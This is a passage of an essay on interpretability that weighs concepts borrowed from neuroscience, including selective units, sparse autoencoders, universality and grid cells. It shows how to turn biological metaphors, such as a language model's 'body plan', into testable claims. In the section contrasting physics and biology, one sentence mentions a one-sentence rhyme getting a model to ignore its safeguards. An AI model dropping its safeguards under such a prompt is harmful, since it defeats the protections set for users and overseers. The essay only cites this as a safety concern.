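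The recordings didn't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also fired at a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not at pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The researchers who found these neurons favoured sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons fires for each person and one neuron can belong to several groups.

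Artificial networks contain similar-looking units. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, a system that matches images with text. The neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. According to the credits of the full paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), two team members found the neuron by looking at the images that activated it most, and a third drew the connection with the brain that became the article's framing. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, so OpenAI also looked for a "San Francisco" neuron, but found none. A network can evidently represent a concept without having a unit dedicated to it.

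Finding a selective unit doesn't show that the network needs it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of images it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. In three image classifiers, the team ablated one unit at a time by fixing its output at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed. If selective units matter most, removing them should reduce performance the most.

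Removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for whole classes and said that the result might not hold for features.

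Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same overall result and then looked at individual classes. They used a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4% because it averages over all 365 classes. A unit's selectivity predicted the largest loss on any single class well, but predicted the overall loss poorly. With 365 classes, at least one will usually lose some accuracy by chance, but chance would not explain why removing a bed detector lowers accuracy most on rooms with beds.

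In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) went further by studying groups of units. They labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a place classifier by comparing each unit's active regions with 1,825 visual concepts. They then ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places, where guessing would score 50%.

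| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The same test gave similar results across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. In a second network, which generates pictures of churches, removing 20 tree units erased more than half the tree pixels and left other objects intact.

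This is good evidence that small groups of meaningful units affect a network's accuracy. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect on accuracy, not for their selectivity, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. It also suggests why class selectivity predicts so little. A snow detector helps identify ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity may be low even though its meaning is clear. Consistent with this, units important to many classes matched visual concepts better than those important to one or none.

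Ablation has another limitation, which is that it tests a network that has already come to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In one network, the penalty reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another, the pair cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, and in the first network a strong reward brought it down to about 25%. The pair also checked whether the penalised networks had moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Even the most selective combinations they could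 find became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their experiment shows that selective units are unnecessary in the sense that a network can learn to do without them. An ordinary network, trained without the penalty, may still use the selective units it has, and the bed detector is evidence that it does. They also tested only image classifiers.

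Results on language models are mixed too. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that one team found that ablating units selective for linguistic properties caused larger losses than ablating less selective ones. Another team found that removing the well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

Redundancy seems to explain much of this. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with unusually readable units, one of which distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing that unit's output had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same information. The paper recommends ablating directions rather than units. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that removing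 a group of units chosen for their selectivity from an image classifier lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while removing random units lowered it by only 3.6 points.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that face-selective units in the model Topo-Omni are "both necessary and sufficient" for face perception. But Topo-Omni is a topographic model, with a layout meant to resemble the brain's, so the result is weak evidence about networks without that design.

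The borrowed hypothesis was partly right. Some units detect recognisable things, and some classes depend heavily on a few of these units. But a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicts its overall importance, and many concepts have no dedicated unit.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

The second loan came with an equation. Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996) proposed that they do so because edges allow the brain to describe a natural scene with few active cells. They treated a patch of a photograph, I, as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each with a strength aᵢ, and searched for the patterns that minimise

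‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch, and S is a penalty that increases with the size of each strength. Trained on photographs of natural scenes, the model learned patterns that were small, oriented edges, even though the researchers had not built edges into it. These patterns were much like the edges that physiologists had found cells responding to.

A sparse autoencoder minimises nearly the same quantity. The network's activations h replace the image patch, the columns of D replace the patterns φᵢ, and the feature strengths z replace aᵢ. If S is the absolute value, the second term becomes λ‖z‖₁, the penalty in the standard SAE. Olshausen and Field found the strengths for each patch by solving a separate minimisation problem, whereas an SAE has an encoder that computes them in one step.

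*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains why the penalty matters. Its SAEs have 32 times as many features as there are activations, so without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could copy each activation into its own feature and leave the rest at zero. This would rebuild the activity perfectly without explaining it. Instead of a penalty, these SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets all others to zero.

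The hypothesis behind SAEs is that a network's activity is a combination of a few meaningful features. Training optimises for low error and high sparsity, so achieving them doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true. Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with existing measurements of cells. Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have no such independent list of the model's features, and the same paper says that judging whether an SAE has found the right ones is "unfortunately a matter of subjective human judgment".

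Interventions are a partial substitute. The grammar study found features in a small Pythia model that mark a noun as plural. Removing them from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, such as "is" instead of "are". Intervening on singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Some of the features the SAEs found on plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so a feature with a sensible name may still do nothing for the task.

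*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports weaker effects in GPT-2. The model had to complete each test sentence with the correct one of two names, and some SAE features responded selectively to particular names. Removing one such feature reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name and barely affected sentences about other names. But removing the five most selective features only reduced the average preference for the correct name from 3.71 to 3.47 (in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities), and the model still answered 98.4% of the sentences correctly. The paper describes the features as "contributory rather than necessary".

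The most active features may not be the ones that matter most to a network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on an image classifier, one trained on activations and the other on each component's contribution to the output. In late layers, the most active features no longer drove the classification and had begun to counteract it.

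Borrowing sparse coding from neuroscience has still been useful, because it gave interpretability a method for finding candidate features, some of which pass causal tests. The comparison with visual cortex adds no evidence for any particular feature. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on randomised networks is a more demanding check.

### Cell theory and universality

In 1839 Theodor Schwann proposed that cells are the basic units of all living things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this as a model for three claims, which they presented as speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks (the universality hypothesis). They also noted that one of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be completely wrong.

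Biology gives some reason to expect universality, since the same cell types recur across species. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can study a circuit once and recognise it in other models; otherwise, they may have to start again with each new one. *Zoom In* offered a few examples from image classifiers, including units that detect curves, which appeared in several networks with different designs.

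Examples like these show that some features recur but not how many. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had already found in 2015 that separately trained image networks learn some features reliably and others only some of the time. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values, and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same text as neurons in the other models.

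That figure is low, given that the models shared a design and training data, which should have made universality easy to find. It is strong evidence against the idea that individual neurons are like cell types, but weaker evidence against universal features, because features need not correspond to individual neurons. Two networks could use the same set of directions but spread them differently over their neurons.

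More recent comparisons, several of which Hu and colleagues summarise, have looked for something more abstract than neurons. Individual features may differ between independently trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupy (the sets of directions they jointly cover) are reproducible. A circuit's algorithm often stays fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out. The grammar study also found similar results in Pythia and the larger models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

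On this evidence, universality holds better for what networks compute than for the parts that compute it. But the hypothesis becomes hard to refute if its supporters can keep changing the level of comparison. When neurons don't match, they can claim that features will, then subspaces, then the algorithm, and any two networks that do the same task are alike if described abstractly enough. The hypothesis is informative only if researchers say beforehand what they are comparing, how closely it has to match, and how much matching they would expect from two networks with nothing in common but the task.

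### Grid cells in trained networks

In the fourth case, researchers used artificial networks to explain a finding about the brain. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, or keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If hexagonal firing is a natural solution to that problem, a network trained to do path integration might develop it too.

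Between 2018 and 2019, Cueva and Wei, Banino and colleagues, and Sorscher and colleagues trained networks to path-integrate and found units with grid-like firing. The results were exciting because they seemed to explain why grid cells exist and to show that training can rediscover a biological solution.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged this interpretation. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to path-integrate, but very few developed grid cells. The results depended heavily on what the networks were trained to output. Grids almost never appeared when the target was the position's coordinates, or the activity of place cells (cells that fire at one location) with an ordinary bell-shaped response. They appeared when the simulated place cells' response had a zone of inhibition around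 its centre, and only for certain widths. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the researchers' choices, rather than the task, had produced the grids.

In *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had predicted this. The theory predicts hexagons when the target has the right spatial structure and the units cannot have negative activity. They argued that the critics had run many of their simulations under conditions in which the theory predicts no hexagons, so the lack of hexagons did not show that the result was fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the reply confirmed their main point, because the conditions that matter have nothing to do with path integration. They added that the theory was at best "occasionally suggestive" of what trained networks do.

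Both sides therefore agree that training a network to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells. They disagree about the additional conditions. The theory explains something about the brain if real place cells have the required shape; otherwise, the modellers have built the result into their assumptions. *Actionable Neural Representations* (Dorrell, Latham and colleagues, 2022) criticises some of these models for using place cells with "bespoke shapes that are not observed experimentally".

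They derive grid cells mathematically, without place cells. Let g(x) be the list of firing rates at position x. Their first requirement is that each movement Δx changes the firing rates in the same way wherever the animal starts:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

where T is a matrix that depends only on the movement. This is their version of path integration, and it forces every cell's firing pattern to be a sum of waves across the floor. On its own it produces meaningless jumbles of waves. Hexagons need two further requirements: firing rates cannot be negative or grow without limit, and the code must clearly distinguish the places that the animal visits.

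The argument is that, because a single wave dips below zero, a cell needs either more waves to fill in the dips or constant extra firing, which uses up its limited activity without helping to tell places apart. The efficient choice is a regular lattice of waves. Very long waves barely change over the area the animal visits, and very short ones are not needed to separate distant places, so the best waves lie in a middle band. A hexagonal lattice fits the most waves into that band.

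Recordings have shown that the joint activity of a group of grid cells lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that path integration, with a few general assumptions, explains the torus but not the cells' hexagonal firing patterns. To test whether a torus implies hexagons, they built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and varied the size of that torus. Individual units had hexagonal firing patterns only at intermediate sizes. The patterns were diffuse on a small torus and closer to squares on a large one. Xu and colleagues leave open what mechanism selects hexagons.

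The original claim, that grid cells emerge from training on path integration, was thus too strong. Good evidence supports the narrower claim that they emerge from path integration combined with particular constraints, though researchers still dispute which of those constraints the brain has. In interpretability research too, a unit that looks like a biological cell can be a product of the training target, and a resemblance reported in a few successful networks is weak evidence until someone reports how many other networks lacked it.

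Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives a similar example from language. Models trained only on written text can predict activity in parts of the human auditory cortex that process speech sounds. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, and when Toneva's team removed information about word length from the model, it could no longer predict this activity. The original prediction alone therefore doesn't show that the model and the brain process language alike.

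### Whether biology is a good guide

The best argument for a biological approach is that description often has to come before theory. Microscopists had been drawing cells for well over a century before Schwann proposed a general theory of them. A researcher who insists on starting with a theory of language models may build it around parts that the models don't have. Lindsey and colleagues instead present their "biology" of a Claude model largely as a set of case studies. Toneva makes a related case for treating AI models as neuroscientists treat mice and fruit flies, which are complex systems that they did not build to test any theory and whose workings they must first discover.

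Borrowed tools have also been more reliable than borrowed concepts. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods shared by the two fields, cites Morcos and colleagues' ablation experiments as an example. The team used a selectivity index and a lesioning method, both from neuroscience, and cast doubt on an assumption that also came from neuroscience. Tools can be used this way because their results don't depend on the assumption being true. Ablating a unit, for example, is equally informative whether or not the unit resembles a brain cell.

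The case against biological words is that they encourage people to assume things about a network instead of testing them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* makes this argument about "neuron" and gives an example of what the assumption led to. In one image classifier, a single neuron responded to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The paper also explains why a single position in a network's lists of numbers need not mean anything. Suppose a network represents "noun", "singular" and "animal" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the network contains only linear operations, someone could rewrite it to use three different lists in which every position is involved in every concept, without changing its outputs.

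This argument is about the history of the field and does not come from the grammar experiments. The paper also blames physics, for the word "vector", because the numbers in a physicist's vector usually have separate meanings, such as distance along, across and up.

Interpretability researchers may also have borrowed an older view from neuroscience. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists moved from studying single selective neurons to studying codes spread over whole populations, and then to studying how population activity changes over time. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Much of that work came before the search for meaningful units in image classifiers. If so, more recent biology would have been a good corrective, and the idea's biological origin wasn't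 the problem.

Some researchers would prefer to learn from physics. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the biological approach adds complexity instead of reducing it, because it requires extra networks that produce millions of features, which can combine into an enormous number of circuits. Physicists explained gases with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without following every molecule. These researchers hope to find equally general laws of language models, and the essay cites evidence that different networks follow similar paths during training and that researchers can align the networks' final representations.

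One reader objected that the essay's contrast is too neat, because some systems neuroscience already uses statistical physics, and physics also has plenty of abrupt and messy phenomena. More seriously, the reader argued that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safeguards, a summary that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event that matters for safety. The essay's author replied that features and circuits are useful and that physics should complement them. That seems right, since the two approaches answer different questions. A general law might predict how capable a larger model will be, but explaining why a model gave a particular harmful answer requires looking at the details.

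### What makes a borrowed idea useful

A mathematical formulation doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis borrowed from neuroscience will be useful. Sparse coding was useful and had such a formulation, which the less useful idea of grandmother cells lacked. But the selectivity index is also mathematically precise, and what it measured turned out to predict little about a unit's overall importance. The theory of grid cells now has plenty of mathematics, but researchers dispute whether its assumptions hold in the brain.

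A failure condition, meaning a result that would count against the idea, is more useful. The four ideas differ in how easily anybody could state one:

| Borrowed idea | Mathematics that came with it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective units do the important work | An index of selectivity | Ablating selective units does no more damage than ablating others |
| Activity is a sum of a few features | Reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Changing the features has no specific effect on the output |
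| The same parts recur in different networks | None | Few parts match, once researchers have fixed what counts as a part and a match |
| Path integration produces grid cells | Added as the theory developed | Networks learn the task without developing grids |

The first idea was productive even though its simplest form failed. Morcos and colleagues could state what they expected to see, so their negative result led others to distinguish overall accuracy from accuracy on one class, and single units from groups. Universality is the hardest hypothesis to refute, since a supporter can always restate it at a more abstract level. Barwich similarly criticises later defenders of grandmother cells for repeatedly adjusting the definition to fit new observations.

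Revising a hypothesis is reasonable if the new version rules out something that could still happen. Sorscher's group had published their conditions for hexagonal grids before the challenge, so their position is stronger than if they had added the conditions afterwards.

It also helps to have an independent standard of comparison, as Olshausen and Field had in the recorded cells of the visual cortex. Researchers seldom have one for a language model, so it matters even more that they state their claims precisely. Leavitt and Morcos give "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" as an example of a claim about deep neural networks (DNNs) that no experiment could contradict. To test it, researchers would first have to decide what "foundation" means.

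## Restating a metaphor as claims that can be tested

The first step in judging an interpretability finding is to replace its metaphor with plain claims that an experiment could contradict. This takes deliberate effort, because a scientific-sounding phrase can make an explanation more satisfying without explaining anything.

### Why satisfying words need checking

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They showed people descriptions of psychological phenomena with explanations, and asked them to rate how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included irrelevant neuroscience.

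One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they themselves know. The extra neuroscience was a statement attributing the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which locates the effect in the brain without explaining why it happens.

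The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

Two later experiments gave more mixed results. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, who each saw one version of the curse-of-knowledge item. On a scale from −2 to +2, good explanations averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. Bad explanations averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable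 only after about 400 students, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 22 students in the original study.

The team then ran a preregistered online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 phenomena. People with little expertise gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience, and the effect shrank as expertise grew (P < 0.001). Unlike the original study, this one found no significant evidence that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. Participants also distinguished poorly between good and bad explanations, which averaged 0.89 and 0.20 respectively on the original seven-point scale.

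A meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite pooled 60 experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on their satisfaction and sense of understanding was about three times as large as the effect on whether they agreed with what they read. A greater sense of understanding is still a problem for science, because researchers who feel that they understand a result have less reason to test it further.

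All these experiments used neuroscience to explain human psychology, so applying their results to biological words in AI papers is an inference. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that people also prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained, which is closer to the case of a metaphor. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were also more satisfying. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies showing that length alone does not account for the effect of neuroscience.

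Computer scientists face a similar problem when they name parts of their programs. If a programmer calls a routine UNDERSTAND, readers may assume that it understands something, even though the programmer has not shown that it does. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's glossary entry, *Wishful Mnemonics*, gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE as examples.

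Interpretability researchers are in a somewhat better position than programmers who name code they wrote, because they name parts they have found in a model and usually have some evidence for the name. The name can still imply more than the evidence supports. A simple check is to replace it with an arbitrary one, such as "component 12", and reread the paper. If a conclusion no longer seems to follow, it depended on the name.

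### Listing and sorting what the metaphor implies

Renaming works for a single component. An extended metaphor, which compares many things at once, needs a longer procedure:

1. Write the metaphor down as a comparison, stating what in the network corresponds to what in the organism.
2. List what else would be true of the network if the comparison held.
3. Sort the items into those that researchers have shown to hold, those known to fail and those that nobody has tested.
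4. For each untested item, state a result that would refute it.
5. Rewrite the finding without the metaphor and see what is lost.

Listing a metaphor's claims can reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. Some interpretability researchers describe their aim as carving networks at their joints. Williams and colleagues point out that this phrase rests on the assumption that a network has one natural set of parts, whatever the researcher wants to explain. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its settings. Researchers who accept the assumption see this as a defect, but it could also mean that several descriptions are useful for different purposes, as biologists study both organs and cells. Once the assumption is stated, researchers can look for evidence against it, such as different sets of parts that predict the effects of interventions equally well.

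The sorting comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) credits the terms to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called known similarities the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar system that may or may not have a counterpart in the other one. The philosopher Mary Hesse used these terms in 1966 to set out requirements for a good scientific analogy. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which somebody might draw up when wondering whether people live on the moon:

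| Earth | Moon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | Positive |
| Has an atmosphere | Has no atmosphere | Negative |
| Has humans | Unknown | Neutral |

Hesse asked how the facts about Earth are connected. Humans need air but not a spherical planet, so the missing atmosphere matters far more than the shared shape. Counting similarities and differences wouldn't settle the question, because there is one of each. Hesse required a causal relation between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential.

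The encyclopedia calls the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. Points attract the electrical fluid, and he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He didn't know of a cause connecting the twelve properties to this one, but the analogy was a good reason to investigate. He ended his list with "Let the experiment be made", correctly treating lightning's attraction to points as untested.

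Irrelevant similarities don't support a conclusion, however exact they are. The encyclopedia gives the example of two relations that obey the same logical rules: "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. No formal rule can identify the relevant similarities, so whoever sorts them has to know something about both systems.

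### The embryology of a small language model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) suits the procedure well because it develops a biological metaphor at length and reports its checks in detail. The paper compares a model in training to a growing embryo. Pieces of text correspond to cells, and a list of measurements for each piece corresponds to a cell's gene expression profile, the record of how active its genes are.

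The model is tiny by current standards, with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. The team trained four copies for 50,000 steps each, with a different random seed for each, so the starting weights and the order of the training text differed between copies.

The measurements are called susceptibilities. Each one relates a single attention head to a single token in its context. Roughly speaking, the researchers make many small random changes to the head's weights and record the effect on two quantities. One is the model's overall error. The other is its error on the chosen token, compared with its average error. The susceptibility is the covariance of these two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, with the sign reversed:

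χ = −Cov(change in overall error, error on this token − average error)

Suppose a passage contains "the cat" twice, and the token is the second "cat". If the changes that harm the model overall especially harm its prediction of this token, χ is negative. The head apparently helps to predict the token, and the team says it "expresses" the token. If changes that harm the model overall tend to improve its prediction of this token, χ is positive, and the team says the head "suppresses" the token.

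Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The team computed them for 260,000 tokens from 13 collections of text, including computer code, patents and emails. They plotted the results with UMAP, which arranges points from a many-dimensional space in two or three dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Biologists make the same kind of plot from gene expression profiles.

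UMAP plots can mislead because they distort distances between groups that are far apart and make the points look more evenly spread than they are. Wang and colleagues state these limits and cite Chari and Pachter's *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), a critique of such plots in biology. The method was therefore already in dispute in the field it was borrowed from.

When the team coloured the tokens by type (such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces), the picture at the end of training looked like a long striped animal, which they named the "rainbow serpent". They labelled its ends and sides with anatomical terms and called its overall arrangement a "body plan".

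### Sorting the anatomical terms

For the "body plan", the positive analogy is that tokens of the same type lie near one another and that the arrangement is similar in all four models. The picture is also long and thin, like a serpent, but this needs a less biological explanation. The team calculated principal components, the directions that capture the most variation among the points. At the end of training, the first component accounted for 95.19% of the variance and the second for 2.62%. A token's position along the first component reflects its average susceptibility across all 16 heads, so the serpent is long because the heads largely express the same tokens and suppress the same tokens.

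The long shape also isn't evidence that training has organised the tokens by type, because the first component accounted for even more of the variance (98.81%) at step 900, when tokens of different types were still mostly mixed.

The negative analogy is large. Unlike cells, tokens don't divide, grow or send signals to one another. More importantly, each point in the picture is a piece of text, so the picture isn't the map of the model's parts that the phrase "body plan" suggests. A cluster shows only that the 16 heads respond to certain pieces of text in a similar way. It doesn't show which parts of the model account for the grouping.

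The "dorsal-ventral" (back-to-belly) axis has the best support of the three terms. It is the second principal component and separates word endings from induction patterns, which are repeated phrases like "the cat … the cat". Earlier researchers had used other methods to find the circuit that completes such phrases in this model. The circuit's first-layer heads track the current token and the one before it, and its second-layer heads use this kind of information to predict the repetition. Within each layer, the second component gives its most positive weights to the heads in this circuit.

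The timing also fits. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of the induction tokens' variance along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the serpent visibly thickened. Earlier measurements showed that most of the induction circuit's growth occurred in the same period. This is good evidence of a link between the circuit and the second component, because the two sets of measurements could have disagreed. Wang and colleagues call the thickening a "direct consequence" of the circuit, but a match in timing and in the heads involved doesn't establish that. The words "back" and "belly" add no evidence, since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the team could have swapped the labels.

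The new discovery is the "spacing fin", which consists of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Towards its outer edge, the tokens follow longer and longer runs of spacing tokens, in one case 665. A model might well benefit from keeping track of such runs, because spacing is the most common type of token in some of the text, such as computer code.

To guard against shapes that UMAP had created, the team redrew the pictures with settings from 15 neighbours per point to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed anything that did not appear in all of them. But the fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.39% of the variance. The team infers that the remaining components, which account for 1.61%, set the fin apart.

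The fin can still be real despite that small share, since the second component is also small and corresponds to a known circuit. The team also averaged the original susceptibilities, without UMAP, and found that they changed with the number of preceding spaces. But the size of the fin in the picture doesn't show how important it is in the model.

These results also don't show that the model counts. At the end of a run of 300 spaces, the context is mostly spaces, so the heads might respond to the proportion of spaces, or to the lack of any recent words, without keeping a count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete explanation of how the model handles runs of spaces.

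### What the seeds show, and what further claims would need

All four models, trained from different seeds, had the long axis, the separation of induction patterns from word endings, and a fin, so the arrangement was not an accident of a single set of starting weights. The heads that formed the induction circuit differed between models, so the similarity is in the overall pattern of responses rather than the roles of individual heads.

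The four models shared their design, their training text and their tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so we can't tell from their agreement what would happen if any of these changed. The tokeniser matters especially for the fin, because it often makes a separate token of a space that other tokenisers would attach to the next word. Wang and colleagues say that this probably influenced the result, and that the method's usefulness for larger models is an open question. In their conclusion, they suggest more boldly that language models may be discovering "fundamental organizational principles".

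A cluster of spacing tokens separated from the main body during training in only two of the four models. The team doesn't know why, and it examined the other seeds less closely than the first.

The paper's opening compares training to the growth of an organism with specialised organs. An organ is a set of connected parts that does a job for the whole animal, and damage to it impairs that job. To call the fin an organ, researchers would have to find the heads responsible for it and show that ablating them harms predictions after runs of spaces much more than other predictions. The paper says that the fin is "not obviously encoded by a small subset of heads".

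"Development" can mean only that the susceptibilities change during training, which they do. In embryology it usually implies that later structures depend on earlier ones. An earlier study found that the previous-token heads begin to form before the induction heads, which is the order such a dependence would produce. But one thing can regularly precede another without causing it. Testing whether the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads requires an intervention during training.

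The untested claims, each with a result that would count against it, are as follows:

| Term | Untested claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Body plan | Language models in general arrange tokens this way | A larger model, or one with another tokeniser, has a different arrangement |
| Dorsal-ventral axis | The induction circuit causes the thickening | The thickening appears even when researchers stop the circuit from forming |
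| Spacing fin | The model counts the spaces in a run | A token's place in the fin depends on how many spaces the whole context contains, not on the length of the run |
| Organ | A particular set of heads handles runs of spaces | Every ablation that harms predictions after such runs harms other predictions just as much |
| Development | Induction heads depend on the earlier previous-token heads | Induction heads form on schedule when researchers block the previous-token heads |

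Most of these experiments should be feasible, because training a model with 3 million parameters is cheap.

### Rewriting the finding without the metaphor

Without the anatomical metaphor, the finding might be stated this way. In four small models with the same design and training text, the attention heads' susceptibilities differ between types of token. Most of the variation is common to all the heads. A smaller part separates repeated phrases from word endings, and it grows while a known circuit for repetition is forming. A still smaller part varies with the number of spaces before a token.

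This version keeps every measurement but leaves out three suggestions that still need evidence: that the picture shows the model's own parts, that these parts form a whole, and that each stage of training prepares the next.

Restating a metaphor literally may not capture everything it brings to mind. Bartha describes Max Black's view, which Hesse adopted, that a metaphor can't be reduced to literal language because each of the two systems it compares changes how people see the other. But a paper's evidence consists of measurements, which authors can report literally. If a conclusion disappears when they restate the metaphor, they should add either an experiment that supports it or a statement that it is speculation.

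The metaphor may also have helped the researchers in a way that the plain version leaves out. After seeing that the induction circuit changed the serpent's shape, they looked for other large changes in its "anatomy" and found the fin. A series of coloured plots might have led them to it without any talk of animals, but the comparison with embryology gave them a reason to make the plots. The metaphor's usefulness in the search is not evidence for or against the claim that the model counts spaces.

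### Restatements that cannot fail

A plain restatement is useless if it is so weak that no result could refute it. "The model's internal structure changes during training" is an obvious example, since training consists of changing the model's weights. A more technical one is the statement that each head expresses some tokens and suppresses others. This sounds like a discovery, but it follows from the definition of susceptibility. The definition subtracts the average error, so the differences from that average cancel out over the whole distribution of text:

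average χ = −Cov(change in overall error, average error − average error) = 0

If a head's susceptibilities average zero and are not all zero, some must be positive and others negative, even in a model that has learned nothing.

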